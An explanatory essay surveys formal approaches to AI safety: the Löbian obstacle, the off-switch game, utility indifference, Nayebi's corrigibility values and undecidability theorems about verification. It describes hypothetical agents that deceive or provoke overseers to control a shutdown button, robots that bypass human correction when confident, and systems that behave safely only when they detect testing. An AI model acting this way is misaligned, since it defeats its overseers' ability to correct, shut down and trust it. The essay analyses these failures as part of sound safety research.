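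Automated search is good at finding such gaps. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers. It met the specification, but engineers could see the trick and tighten the wording. A much more capable AI would search far more options, and people might not get to revise the wording afterwards.

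Definitions of friendliness are also hard to check. Everyone agrees on what it means for a list to be in alphabetical order, so a programmer can check a formal definition of sorting against that shared understanding. A definition of friendliness can be checked only against people's judgements of particular outcomes. People disagree about those outcomes, and they can't judge ones they haven't thought of.

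### What the narrower properties leave out

The easiest property to state is that a system never enters any of a list of states. The water heater theorem in the previous section was of this kind. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who wants formal proofs to protect important systems, gives the example that no adversary in a specified class can make a system leak its cryptographic keys. Keys are strings of bits, so an engineer can define a leak fairly exactly. An invariant can cover runs of any length. Many specifications in guaranteed safe AI, which relies on mathematical models of the physical world, take this form.

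Proving a list of specific properties guarantees nothing about what the list leaves out. A system that keeps its keys secret might still help someone make a weapon, and a machine that is switched off also keeps its keys secret but does nothing useful. Adding broader properties such as "no one dies because of the system" brings back the original difficulty of stating the property precisely, because someone then has to define "because of".

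Goal preservation avoids the question of what the goal should be. It only requires comparing a successor's goal with its predecessor's, which can be done precisely if both goals are written as code. Yudkowsky's proposed theorem and Goertzel's conjecture about GOLEM were both about this property. However, goal preservation protects a terrible goal as well as a good one.

Corrigibility means accepting correction and shutdown by the people responsible for the system. It is attractive because designers do not have to get the goal right the first time if they can still change it. A definition can refer to something simple, such as a button. But the good a corrigible AI does depends on those people noticing problems in time and wanting good things, and an AI that accepts correction from a tyrant is still corrigible. The definition must also rule out manipulating the person who decides whether to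 press the button, and manipulation is almost as hard to define as harm.

### Why a reasoner cannot prove that it should trust its copy

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in logic that affects goal preservation. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The obvious way to build such an agent conflicts with a theorem that Martin Löb proved in the 1950s.

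Suppose a parent agent reasons in a theory $T$, a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action only if it has proved in $T$ that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a child that uses the same theory and follows the same rule.

1. The parent needs a proof in $T$ that whatever the child does will be safe.
2. It can't examine the child's future actions one at a time, because a child worth building will think of things that the parent can't predict. It has to reason from the child's rule.
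3. From that rule, it can prove that the child will take an action $b$ only if $T$ proves "$b$ is safe".
4. To conclude that $b$ really is safe, it needs a further principle: if $T$ proves "$b$ is safe", then $b$ is safe.
5. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this principle for a given $b$ only if $T$ can already prove that $b$ is safe.

The parent needs the principle for every action the child might consider. If $T$ proved the principle for every such action, it would also prove that every one is safe, including the disastrous ones. So either the parent can't approve the child or proofs of safety in $T$ are worthless.

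Löb's theorem is surprising, but the proof is short. Write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$", and suppose that $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$. Logicians can construct a sentence $L$ that refers to its own provability, so that $T$ proves $L$ to be equivalent to $\Box L \to P$. The following steps all take place inside $T$:

- If $L$ has a proof, so does $\Box L \to P$, because the two are equivalent.
- If $L$ has a proof, then $\Box L$ has one too, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that $T$ can reproduce.
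- Together these two proofs give a proof of $P$. Hence $\Box L \to \Box P$.
- By the supposition, $\Box P \to P$. Hence $\Box L \to P$.
- This last statement is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ has now proved $L$. It can therefore also prove $\Box L$, and $P$ follows.

The argument never uses the content of $P$, so it works equally well for "this action is safe" and "0 = 1".

The obstacle concerns proofs that the parent has not seen. If the child shows the parent a proof, the parent can check each step and accept the conclusion. The parent could therefore vet every action of its child, but the child could then act only as fast as the parent could check.

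Giving the parent a stronger theory partly solves the problem. If the parent uses $T$ plus an axiom stating that $T$'s proofs are correct, it can approve a child that uses plain $T$. That child can only approve a grandchild whose theory is weaker again. A designer could start with a billion of these extra axioms, enough for a billion generations, but the AI would lose some of its mathematical power with each rewrite, when the purpose of rewriting was to improve it.

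Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that do not run down in this way. One uses an infinite sequence of theories $T_0, T_1, T_2, \ldots$ in which $T_n$ accepts the proofs of $T_{n+1}$ provided that the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Each theory can check this condition for any particular $n$ by calculation, but none can prove it for every $n$, which blocks Löb's argument. The drawback is that $T_0$ proves that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which almost no mathematician believes.

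That false theorem does less damage than one might expect. If $T_0$ is consistent and proves that a violation never happens, then it never does, for the reason given in the previous section. But $T_0$ can also prove that an event will eventually happen when it never will, and an agent pursuing a goal relies on such claims too.

The other construction adds a whole number $k$ to the theory without specifying its value. The parent can rely on the child's proofs as long as $k$ is above zero, and $k$ falls by one with each generation. People outside the theory can take $k$ to be as large as they like. It is unclear what an agent would be believing if it believed this theory.

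### Trust without proof

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, pointed out that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) tried to turn that observation into a positive result. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A property "tiles" if an agent at one time trusts itself at later times in this sense.

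Demski and colleagues' agents follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses its whole plan at once. Demski and colleagues assume that an agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. Any plan that involves self-modification then has an equivalent without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this theorem unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything in advance has no later decisions to trust.

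Demski and colleagues' main theorem is about an agent that chooses one response at a time and does not know what it will choose later. The theorem needs five assumptions. One is that a self-modification can change only a single response to a single observation, and can't force a further self-modification. Another is that the agent estimates the value of its future best choice as accurately as if it knew what that choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe their results as "mathematical sketches".

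These theorems assume agents very different from trained networks. A network acts without first finding a proof, and nobody has shown that any network maximises expected value over an explicit set of beliefs. Changing a network's parameters usually affects its responses to many inputs at once, which the one-response assumption excludes. The theorems also cover only changes that the agent chooses, whereas today's networks mostly change because developers train them further. An agent's preference for staying as it is would not stop that unless the agent acted to prevent the training, which would preserve its goal but make it less corrigible.

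### The off-switch game

If an AI could benefit from letting people switch it off, its designers would not have to force it to accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would benefit in this way. The paper assumes that people can't correctly write down what they want, so the robot in the game tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what that is.

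The robot can take an action immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Being switched off is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average. If the robot leaves its off switch alone and waits for a human who always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average, 4 more than acting at once.

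Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is worth taking. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing about the action, and waiting would have no advantage.

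Humans make mistakes, of course, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) both take into account. Suppose that the human chooses wrongly with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e,$$

which is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 0.4. That threshold is also the robot's own probability that the action is bad. With these symmetrical payoffs, a robot that thinks an action is probably good should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure should bypass any human who makes mistakes more than 1% of the time.

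For some robots this is the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. But the same reasoning applies to a robot that is confident and wrong. Suppose the robot puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.99 when it is really 0.6, and the human is wrong 2% of the time. The robot estimates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.7, so it acts, although acting is really worth 2 and waiting 5.8.

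The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the robot's initial beliefs match the true probabilities. For a related reason, Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. The satisfaction-maximising AI in their example is uncertain about what people like and will learn from evidence about it. But it will disregard people who say that satisfaction was the wrong thing to measure, because its way of interpreting evidence assumes that satisfaction is the right measure. The main weakness of the off-switch game as a route to corrigibility seems to be that the robot defers only as long as its own model predicts that deferring is useful.

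Later work has added conditions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates a preference, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate the human's values from it. If the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about those values, so a model that outputs a single best guess is dangerous. Garber and colleagues (2025) found that when the human and the robot each see only part of the situation, giving the human more information can make the robot less likely to wait for the human's decision.

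To apply any of this to a trained network, a developer would have to show that the network chooses as if it were weighing human values under uncertainty, with sensible probabilities. Nobody sets those probabilities directly. Training produces whatever functions as those probabilities inside the network, and tests can check it only on a sample of cases.

### How attempts to define corrigibility failed

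Soares and colleagues asked whether a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how good it is, could make an agent corrigible whether or not it was uncertain. They reduced corrigibility to a single shutdown button and set out five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
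4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

One approach is to reward the agent for its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will manipulate people if the shutdown reward is too low or too high. For example, suppose the normal goal is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance somebody will press the button. The agent can deceive people, which lowers that chance to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Either takes effort that reduces the value of the normal goal to 9.

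| Reward for shutting down | Expected value of behaving normally | Of deceiving people | Of provoking people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With a reward of 4, the agent's best choice is to deceive, and with a reward of 20, it is to provoke. A reward of 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. If it received money that made its normal goal worth 30, it would again have a reason to keep people away from the button.

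Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adjusts the reward continually. Let $U_N$ be the utility function for the normal goal, $U_S$ the one for shutting down, and $a$ the agent's first action. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives $U_S + f(a)$, where

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for expected value. The adjustment makes the agent expect the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when told to, and that it will not give up even a tiny amount of value just to change the chance of a press. They also proved in the same theorem that it chooses its first action as if nobody would ever press the button, which leads to two failures.

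Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines stop when somebody presses the button, but this would cause a slight delay. It won't accept even the smallest delay, because the adjustment fully compensates it for any harm the machines do after a shutdown command. The agent is obedient itself but has no reason to make anything it builds obedient, so it fails the fourth requirement.

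In the other failure, an agent watches a coin toss and gets 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so its expected value is 5. If it builds a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button when the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected value given that the button isn't pressed is then 10, so the agent builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

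They suspected that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin, but found the problem with successors harder. They also thought an agent should not protect its shutdown behaviour without limit, because it might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The meaning of "shut down" was also uncertain. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it let go of the machinery at once, but dismantling everything safely could require it to keep running for days. They concluded that the problem was "wide-open".

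The theorems apply to a model with three time steps and a written-down utility function. No one writes a trained network's utility function, so the positive theorems do not transfer to it. The failures are more useful as warnings. A developer who rewards a network for accepting shutdown can check whether it provokes shutdowns, or leaves out the off switch when it writes software for other agents.

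### Nayebi's five ranked values

Ten years later, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a design that does not try to balance the two goals. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that no single reward signal can meet all five requirements in every situation where an agent could tamper with its own reward. The proposed agent therefore adds up five separate scores:

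1. **Deference.** It gets +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses points for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It loses points for changing how well a range of other goals could still be achieved, which is a rough measure of irreversible side effects.
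5. **The task.** It gets a limited reward for doing its job.

The weights on the scores are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for disobedience, lying or irreversible harm. Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, this agent's best policy is to wait, tell the truth, leave the switch alone and avoid side effects, and only then to do the task as well as possible.

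This result does not depend on the agent's uncertainty or the human's competence, which is an improvement on the original game if the aim is obedience. The agent waits because the designer rewards waiting more than anything else, so it would also wait for the toddler in the car.

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. An agent can defer perfectly to someone who approves harmful actions, or do good while ignoring its off switch. To guarantee that the human is no worse off on average, Nayebi assumes that the human presses the switch whenever the available information suggests that the action would be worse than shutting down, and that shutting down is not itself harmful on average. The first assumption is hard to meet when a person is supervising a system cleverer than they are.

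Soares and colleagues rejected a similar idea in 2015, arguing that an agent penalized for deception still has an incentive to find ways of misleading people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared adding penalties to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread. Nayebi's definition of truthfulness is open to this objection because it covers only whether each statement is literally true. An agent that selects true statements to give a false impression still gets the highest score.

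### What the theorems require of a learned system

Nayebi's theorems also cover scores that a network has learned imperfectly, so they are closer to real systems than the other theorems in this section. In a single round, the probability of a safety failure is at most $C(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error in the learned total score. The factor $C$ shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow.

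With weights of 20, 9, 8, 4 and 1, a task reward between −1 and 1, and the most favourable value for the remaining constant, total scores can range from −42 to 29 and $C$ is about 0.66. If the agent plans perfectly and the learned score is never off by more than 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 2.6% per decision.

The word "never" makes that condition hard to meet. Nayebi's summary refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem uses the largest error over every possible history. Developers can estimate average error from a sample, but a limit on the largest error must hold for every history. Nayebi concludes that the remaining work is ordinary machine learning, such as collecting broader data, but ordinary machine learning does not provide such a limit.

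The theorem for many rounds is broader because it covers gradual loss of control and agents that create other agents. It assumes that every new agent inherits the five scores unchanged, so it takes the fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues as a premise. It also discounts later rounds by a factor $\gamma$, counting each one $\gamma$ times as much as the one before.

The conditions on $\gamma$ are so strict that they exclude most practical uses. Three safety margins, which depend on the gaps between the weights, must each exceed $2M\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $M$ is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible task reward multiplied by its weight. The third margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, and $M$ is always more than four times that weight, so $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ must be below 1/8 and $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. This means a reward in the next round must count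 for less than a ninth as much as the same reward in the current round, whereas designers of reinforcement learning systems often set $\gamma$ at around 0.99. Larger weights don't help, because they also increase $M$.

Even below that limit, the guarantee weakens quickly as rounds are added. The bound on the probability of failure contains the sum $1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \cdots$, with one term for each round. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the bound for ten rounds is more than a billion times larger than the bound for one. The guarantee of benefit to the human requires every safe round to be worth at least as much as the best possible round, and even then it holds only if there is no error. The single-round theorems are therefore the useful ones. Someone judging a safety claim based on the multi-round version should ask for the actual values of $\gamma$, the weights and the worst-case error.

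Nayebi suggests ways to measure each score in a language model, such as factual question sets for truthfulness and distances between internal states for side effects. Each measure is a stand-in for the quantity in the theorem, and the theorem does not establish how closely the two match. Nayebi acknowledges that the truthfulness and side-effect measures work over the length of a chat, and that extending them to agents that use tools for hours will need better data.

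### Starting with definitions

In all of these cases, someone chose a definition, proved something about it, and then found that the definition left out part of what they wanted. Cryptographers had the same problem with Rabin's definition of an attack, which was too narrow, and they eventually found better definitions. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was set up to go through this process deliberately for AI. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs; Vinod Vaikuntanathan, another cryptographer; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety systems team to start it.

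RESI's programme in 2026 is to define safety objectives rigorously, work out which are achievable under stated assumptions, and invent mechanisms that achieve them. It also plans to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine several systems. The construction machinery of Soares and colleagues is a simple case of this question. RESI expects definitions and mechanisms to develop together, and expects that impossibility results will sometimes show that researchers need to restate the problem. Possible early topics include delegation, modular designs, incentives and legal mechanisms. RESI plans to use AI agents throughout, for example to look for flaws in proposed definitions and to write and check proofs.

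Goldwasser's own work shows how a good definition can expose a weakness that designers can then remove. In 1982 she and Silvio Micali proposed that encryption is secure if an eavesdropper who sees an encrypted message can work out nothing about the original, apart from its length, that they could not have worked out without seeing it. Encryption that meets this definition has to involve some randomness, since otherwise an eavesdropper could tell when someone sent the same message twice.

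The analogy has limits, because an eavesdropper either learns something about the message or doesn't, and nobody has found an equally clear test for whether an AI has manipulated someone. Cryptographic guarantees also depend on assumptions about which problems are hard. RESI points out that the classic inventions have withstood decades of attack. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #87* that on 2 December 2026 the US government said AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had independently discovered flaws in cryptography used to secure internet traffic.

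This is a setback for the affected systems more than for the method. Goldwasser and Micali's definition does not specify a particular hard problem, so cryptographers can judge a replacement system by the same standard. Definitions of AI safety might similarly outlast the first mechanisms built to satisfy them. Unlike a broken cipher, though, a superintelligence whose guarantee has failed may be impossible to replace.

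RESI answers the question of whether its approach is fast enough with "It has to be." It adds that foundational fields can move quickly once the right people are working on the right questions, and that partial results can improve current systems in the meantime. Cryptography supports the claim about partial results better than the claim about speed. Rabin's theorem was useful despite its narrow definition of an attack, but nearly twenty years later, attacks outside such definitions still succeeded against servers.

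## Checking what the impossibility theorems rule out

Even when people agree on a definition of safety, they may be unable to verify that a system meets it. Several theorems limit what can be verified, and a series of papers with conclusive-sounding titles has applied them to AI. Most of the theorems are correct, but they often rule out less than the papers conclude. Someone judging one of these results needs to find the exact statement that nobody can prove or decide, then check which systems it covers and what the verifier is required to do. Giving the right answer about every possible program is far harder than proving the safety of one program that was designed to be easy to verify.

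### Why no checker can sort every program

Suppose a checker could read any program and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether the program would ever perform a forbidden action such as opening a safe. Anyone with this checker could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually stops or runs forever:

1. Choose any program $M$ and any input $w$.
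2. Choose an unsafe program $Q$, which opens the safe as soon as it starts.
3. Write a program $P$ that simulates $M$ on $w$ without touching the safe, and then runs $Q$.
4. If $M$ stops, $Q$ starts and opens the safe. If $M$ runs forever, $P$ never reaches $Q$ and the safe stays closed.
5. $P$ is therefore unsafe exactly when $M$ stops on $w$, so the checker's verdict on $P$ settles whether $M$ stops.

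Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a program $D$ could determine whether any program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program $G$ that reads a program's text and uses $D$ to check whether that program stops when its input is its own text. $G$ runs forever if $D$'s output is "stops", and stops if the output is "runs forever". When $G$ runs on its own text, $D$'s output is wrong either way. So $D$ can't exist, and neither can a checker that could be used to build it.

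Kang and Kim state two conditions for this argument. At least one program must be unsafe, and a simulation that runs first must neither break the safety rule nor prevent $Q$ from breaking it afterwards. A time limit on programs violates the second condition, because a long simulation could use up the time before $Q$ starts.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of a program's input-output behavior. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

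So no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. Kang and Kim point out that people misread this to mean that nobody can prove any particular program safe. A program with no instruction for opening the safe is plainly safe. The invariant for the water heater covered runs of every length. A checker can even be right every time it gives a verdict, if it is allowed to sometimes give none.

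Some short programs are hard to prove safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens the safe if one is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. It passes every test, because nobody has found an exception below $4 \times 10^{18}$.

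### The first arguments against provable friendliness

In September 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published a piece called "Unprovability of Friendly AI". According to Nintil's 2016 blog post *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, Legg's proof sketch "wasn't solid" in the end. As a reader's comment on the post outlines it, the argument is that proving an AI both powerful and safe would include proving that it is powerful, which limits like those Gödel found rule out.

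The same reader identified the gap. A proof can assume that the AI is powerful and show that it is then safe.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) applied the argument about the safe to harming humans. They imagined a function that decides, for any program and any input, whether running the program will harm humans. They then described a program that simulates an arbitrary machine and harms humans if the machine stops. The argument proves that the function cannot exist. They concluded that containing a superintelligence is an incomputable problem, because their definition of containment requires this function.

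In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI, quotes an earlier version of the proof and notes that it works "only for arbitrary programs". The proof also assumes unlimited memory, so strictly speaking it does not apply to any real computer. An operator who runs only programs they can vouch for does not need a function that judges all programs.

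### Designing a system so that a proof exists

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, replies that designers can choose a system whose safety they can prove, so nobody has to work out how to control a machine that arrives finished. "If that were the task, we would be toast," he writes. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem. They want the architecture to guarantee alignment and to ensure that the AI always stops after a finite number of steps. Kang and Kim likewise recommend that engineers make sure a proof exists before they deploy a system containing an agent.

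The price is that people must give up some systems that are safe. Pérez-Acle's theorem shows why they can't avoid this. It concerns an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper with two rulebooks, one for programs that may run and one for programs that may not. A rulebook can cover infinitely many programs, but every verdict needs a certificate, which is a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle proved that no two rulebooks can classify every program correctly under any of these rules:

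- **Never perform a forbidden action.** A prohibitive rulebook can cover every violation, since a record of the run is a certificate. No permissive rulebook can cover all the safe programs and nothing else.
- **Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds.** Neither rulebook can be exact.
- **Eventually answer every request.** Again, neither can be exact.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given permissive rulebook leaves out. The program searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook contained such a certificate, the program would be unsafe and the rulebook would be wrong. A correct rulebook therefore has no certificate for the program, so the search never ends and the safe stays closed. The program is only slightly longer than the software that checks the certificates.

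The impossibility theorems depend on the assumptions that programs can run forever with unlimited memory and that the rulebooks must cover every program. A gatekeeper that may reject some safe programs needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. For example, the eBPF verifier checks small extensions to an operating system's core, admits those it can prove safe, and rejects the rest.

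Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine of a few very small sizes to measure how many safe machines a crude list excludes. A rule that admitted only machines with no forbidden action anywhere accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five, though better proof methods would accept more.

Another option is to replace the rule with one that can be checked from a finite record, such as "publish a signed statement before acting". But a program can publish the statement and then do harm.

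### What finite memory changes

Finite memory makes safety decidable in principle, because a program with $m$ bits of memory that has not opened the safe after $2^m$ steps has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Pérez-Acle proved that there is no general shortcut. Any checker that is always right about what programs do within $T$ steps must take roughly $T$ steps to check some program. That program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any early verdict is wrong.

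On real computers, a checker that must be right about every program is possible in principle but would require an infeasible amount of computation. A checker can still use an invariant to settle the question quickly for a particular program.

Hard cases also seem to be rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running them for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but running them for 128 steps missed none. An AI trying to get code past a gatekeeper would not write it at random, so these figures are weak evidence about that case.

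*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) objects that finite memory does not solve the problem with Melo and colleagues' approach. Checking one finite machine is possible, though often impractical, but a safety guarantee for AGI would have to hold on every finite hardware configuration. Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) shows that no procedure can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure.

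This result also concerns all sentences at once, but a developer needs to prove only one, about one design, and can often use the same invariant to prove it for every memory size.

### Theorems about complexity

Other papers start from Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity.

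Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an AI's input, its output and a safety policy as one string $x$. The theorem is that for any sound verifier, once $n$ is large enough, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form

$$x \text{ complies with the policy, and } K(x) > n.$$

Suppose a sound verifier could prove, for some $x$, that no description of $x$ is shorter than $n$ bits, where $n$ is a million. Someone could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that proves such a statement, and prints that $x$. If the fixed part of the program takes 10,000 bits, specifying $n$ adds only about 20 more. The program is then a description of $x$ about 10,020 bits long, so the proved statement is false. A sound verifier can't prove a false statement, so it can't prove this for any $x$.

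Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of all strings comply, so compliant cases of high complexity exist. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above any given complexity.

That conclusion does not follow. The proof uses only the claim about complexity, and it would work just as well if "complies with the policy" were replaced by "has an even number of digits". For example, a policy might require a car to brake whatever its cameras show. However complex the camera data are, a verifier can certify every compliant case by checking that the output is "brake". It can't prove that the data are complex, but it doesn't need to in order to certify compliance. This is true of both real and idealised systems.

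Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each output. But a fixed program would have to check those proofs, so the conclusion would limit them too if it were right.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had used the same method for guardrails, the filters that block unacceptable prompts. Vassilev's theorem is that for every checker there is a truth it cannot verify. In the proof, that truth is that every algorithm that outputs a certain prompt is longer than $n$. Vassilev infers that every policy will have some prompts that evade it, but a filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, although a useless one. A second version of the theorem covers systems that accept prompts of limited length, but its unverifiable truth is also about the length of algorithms. Attackers do get past real guardrails,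 but the evidence for that is their attacks rather than the theorem.

Legg's doctoral thesis uses complexity more soundly. He proved that very powerful programs for predicting sequences must be complex. Proving that a program was that powerful would therefore also prove that it was complex, and such a proof runs into the same barrier. The result limits proofs of a program's ability but leaves open proofs that assume that ability.

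### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's main result concerns a system that has a safety property now and is about to rewrite itself. An update rule turns any program into its successor. The theorem assumes that a program which never answers counts as unsafe and stays unsafe after the update, that the update depends only on what the program computes, and that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under these conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

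Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can predict whether a program already known to be safe will remain safe. The paper's own example contradicts this. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update deletes its answers to every input except 0. Every updated program is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm can predict that a safe program won't remain safe. The undecidable question is whether the program is safe before the update.

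The paper also concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A different update rule shows that this conclusion is too strong. Under this rule, if a program answers input 0 with an even number $k$, its successor answers every input with $k+2$. Otherwise, its successor never answers any input. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions. If the first program always answers 0, its successor always answers 2, the next always answers 4, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, but an easy invariant proves that every program in the sequence answers every input.

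The prediction is impossible for some update rules, such as one under which the successor answers only until an arbitrary program chosen by the current version stops. So designers have to restrict how a system may change. Yudkowsky proposed one such restriction, that an AI make only changes it has proved safe, but the Löbian obstacle is a separate difficulty for this proposal.

For a deployed system with finite memory, developers can also check each new version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if the new version starts acting before the check is finished, it runs uncertified in the meantime. Making it wait prevents this but delays the update.

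### What behaviour alone can show

All of these theorems allow the verifier to read the program. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers an evaluator who sees only behaviour. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes a finite set of interactions.
- A system may act differently depending on clues that it is being tested.
- Two possible systems behave identically in all the tested interactions and differently elsewhere.

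Then no test restricted to those interactions can tell the two systems apart. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails. An agent that takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a shortcut through the lava otherwise passes every test.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption. But unlike the results based on the halting problem, this result applies fully to real systems with finite memory and a fixed design. Santos-Grueiro calls it a conditional limitation, not a universal impossibility. The result does not give the probability that a model that passes its tests is of the dangerous kind, and it does not cover evidence from inside the model.

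A further result gives evaluators something to aim for. Let $V$ be the largest difference between testing and deployment in the probability of any kind of action, and let $I$ measure how much the system's observations reveal about which of the two it is in. If testing and deployment are equally likely beforehand, then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

If $I$ is 0.005 in natural units of information, no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in deployment than in testing. To lower that limit to 1 point, $I$ has to be a hundred times smaller. The observations include the prompts, so the tests would have to be almost indistinguishable from real use, which is especially hard for situations that have never occurred.

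### Whether guarantees for general AI are hopeless

Yampolskiy accepts that designers could build a provable system despite Rice's theorem, but he doubts that they will. In 2020 he compared the 10,000 or more people at a leading machine-learning conference with the 100 or so at its safety workshop. He estimated that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as their colleagues, the first AGI would have at most about a 9% chance of being designed with safety in mind from the start. Otherwise, people would have to deal with an arbitrary program.

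Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build what, so the figure deserves little weight. The worry behind it is better founded, because developers select a trained network for its performance, and nothing in that process ensures that a safety proof exists or that anyone could find it.

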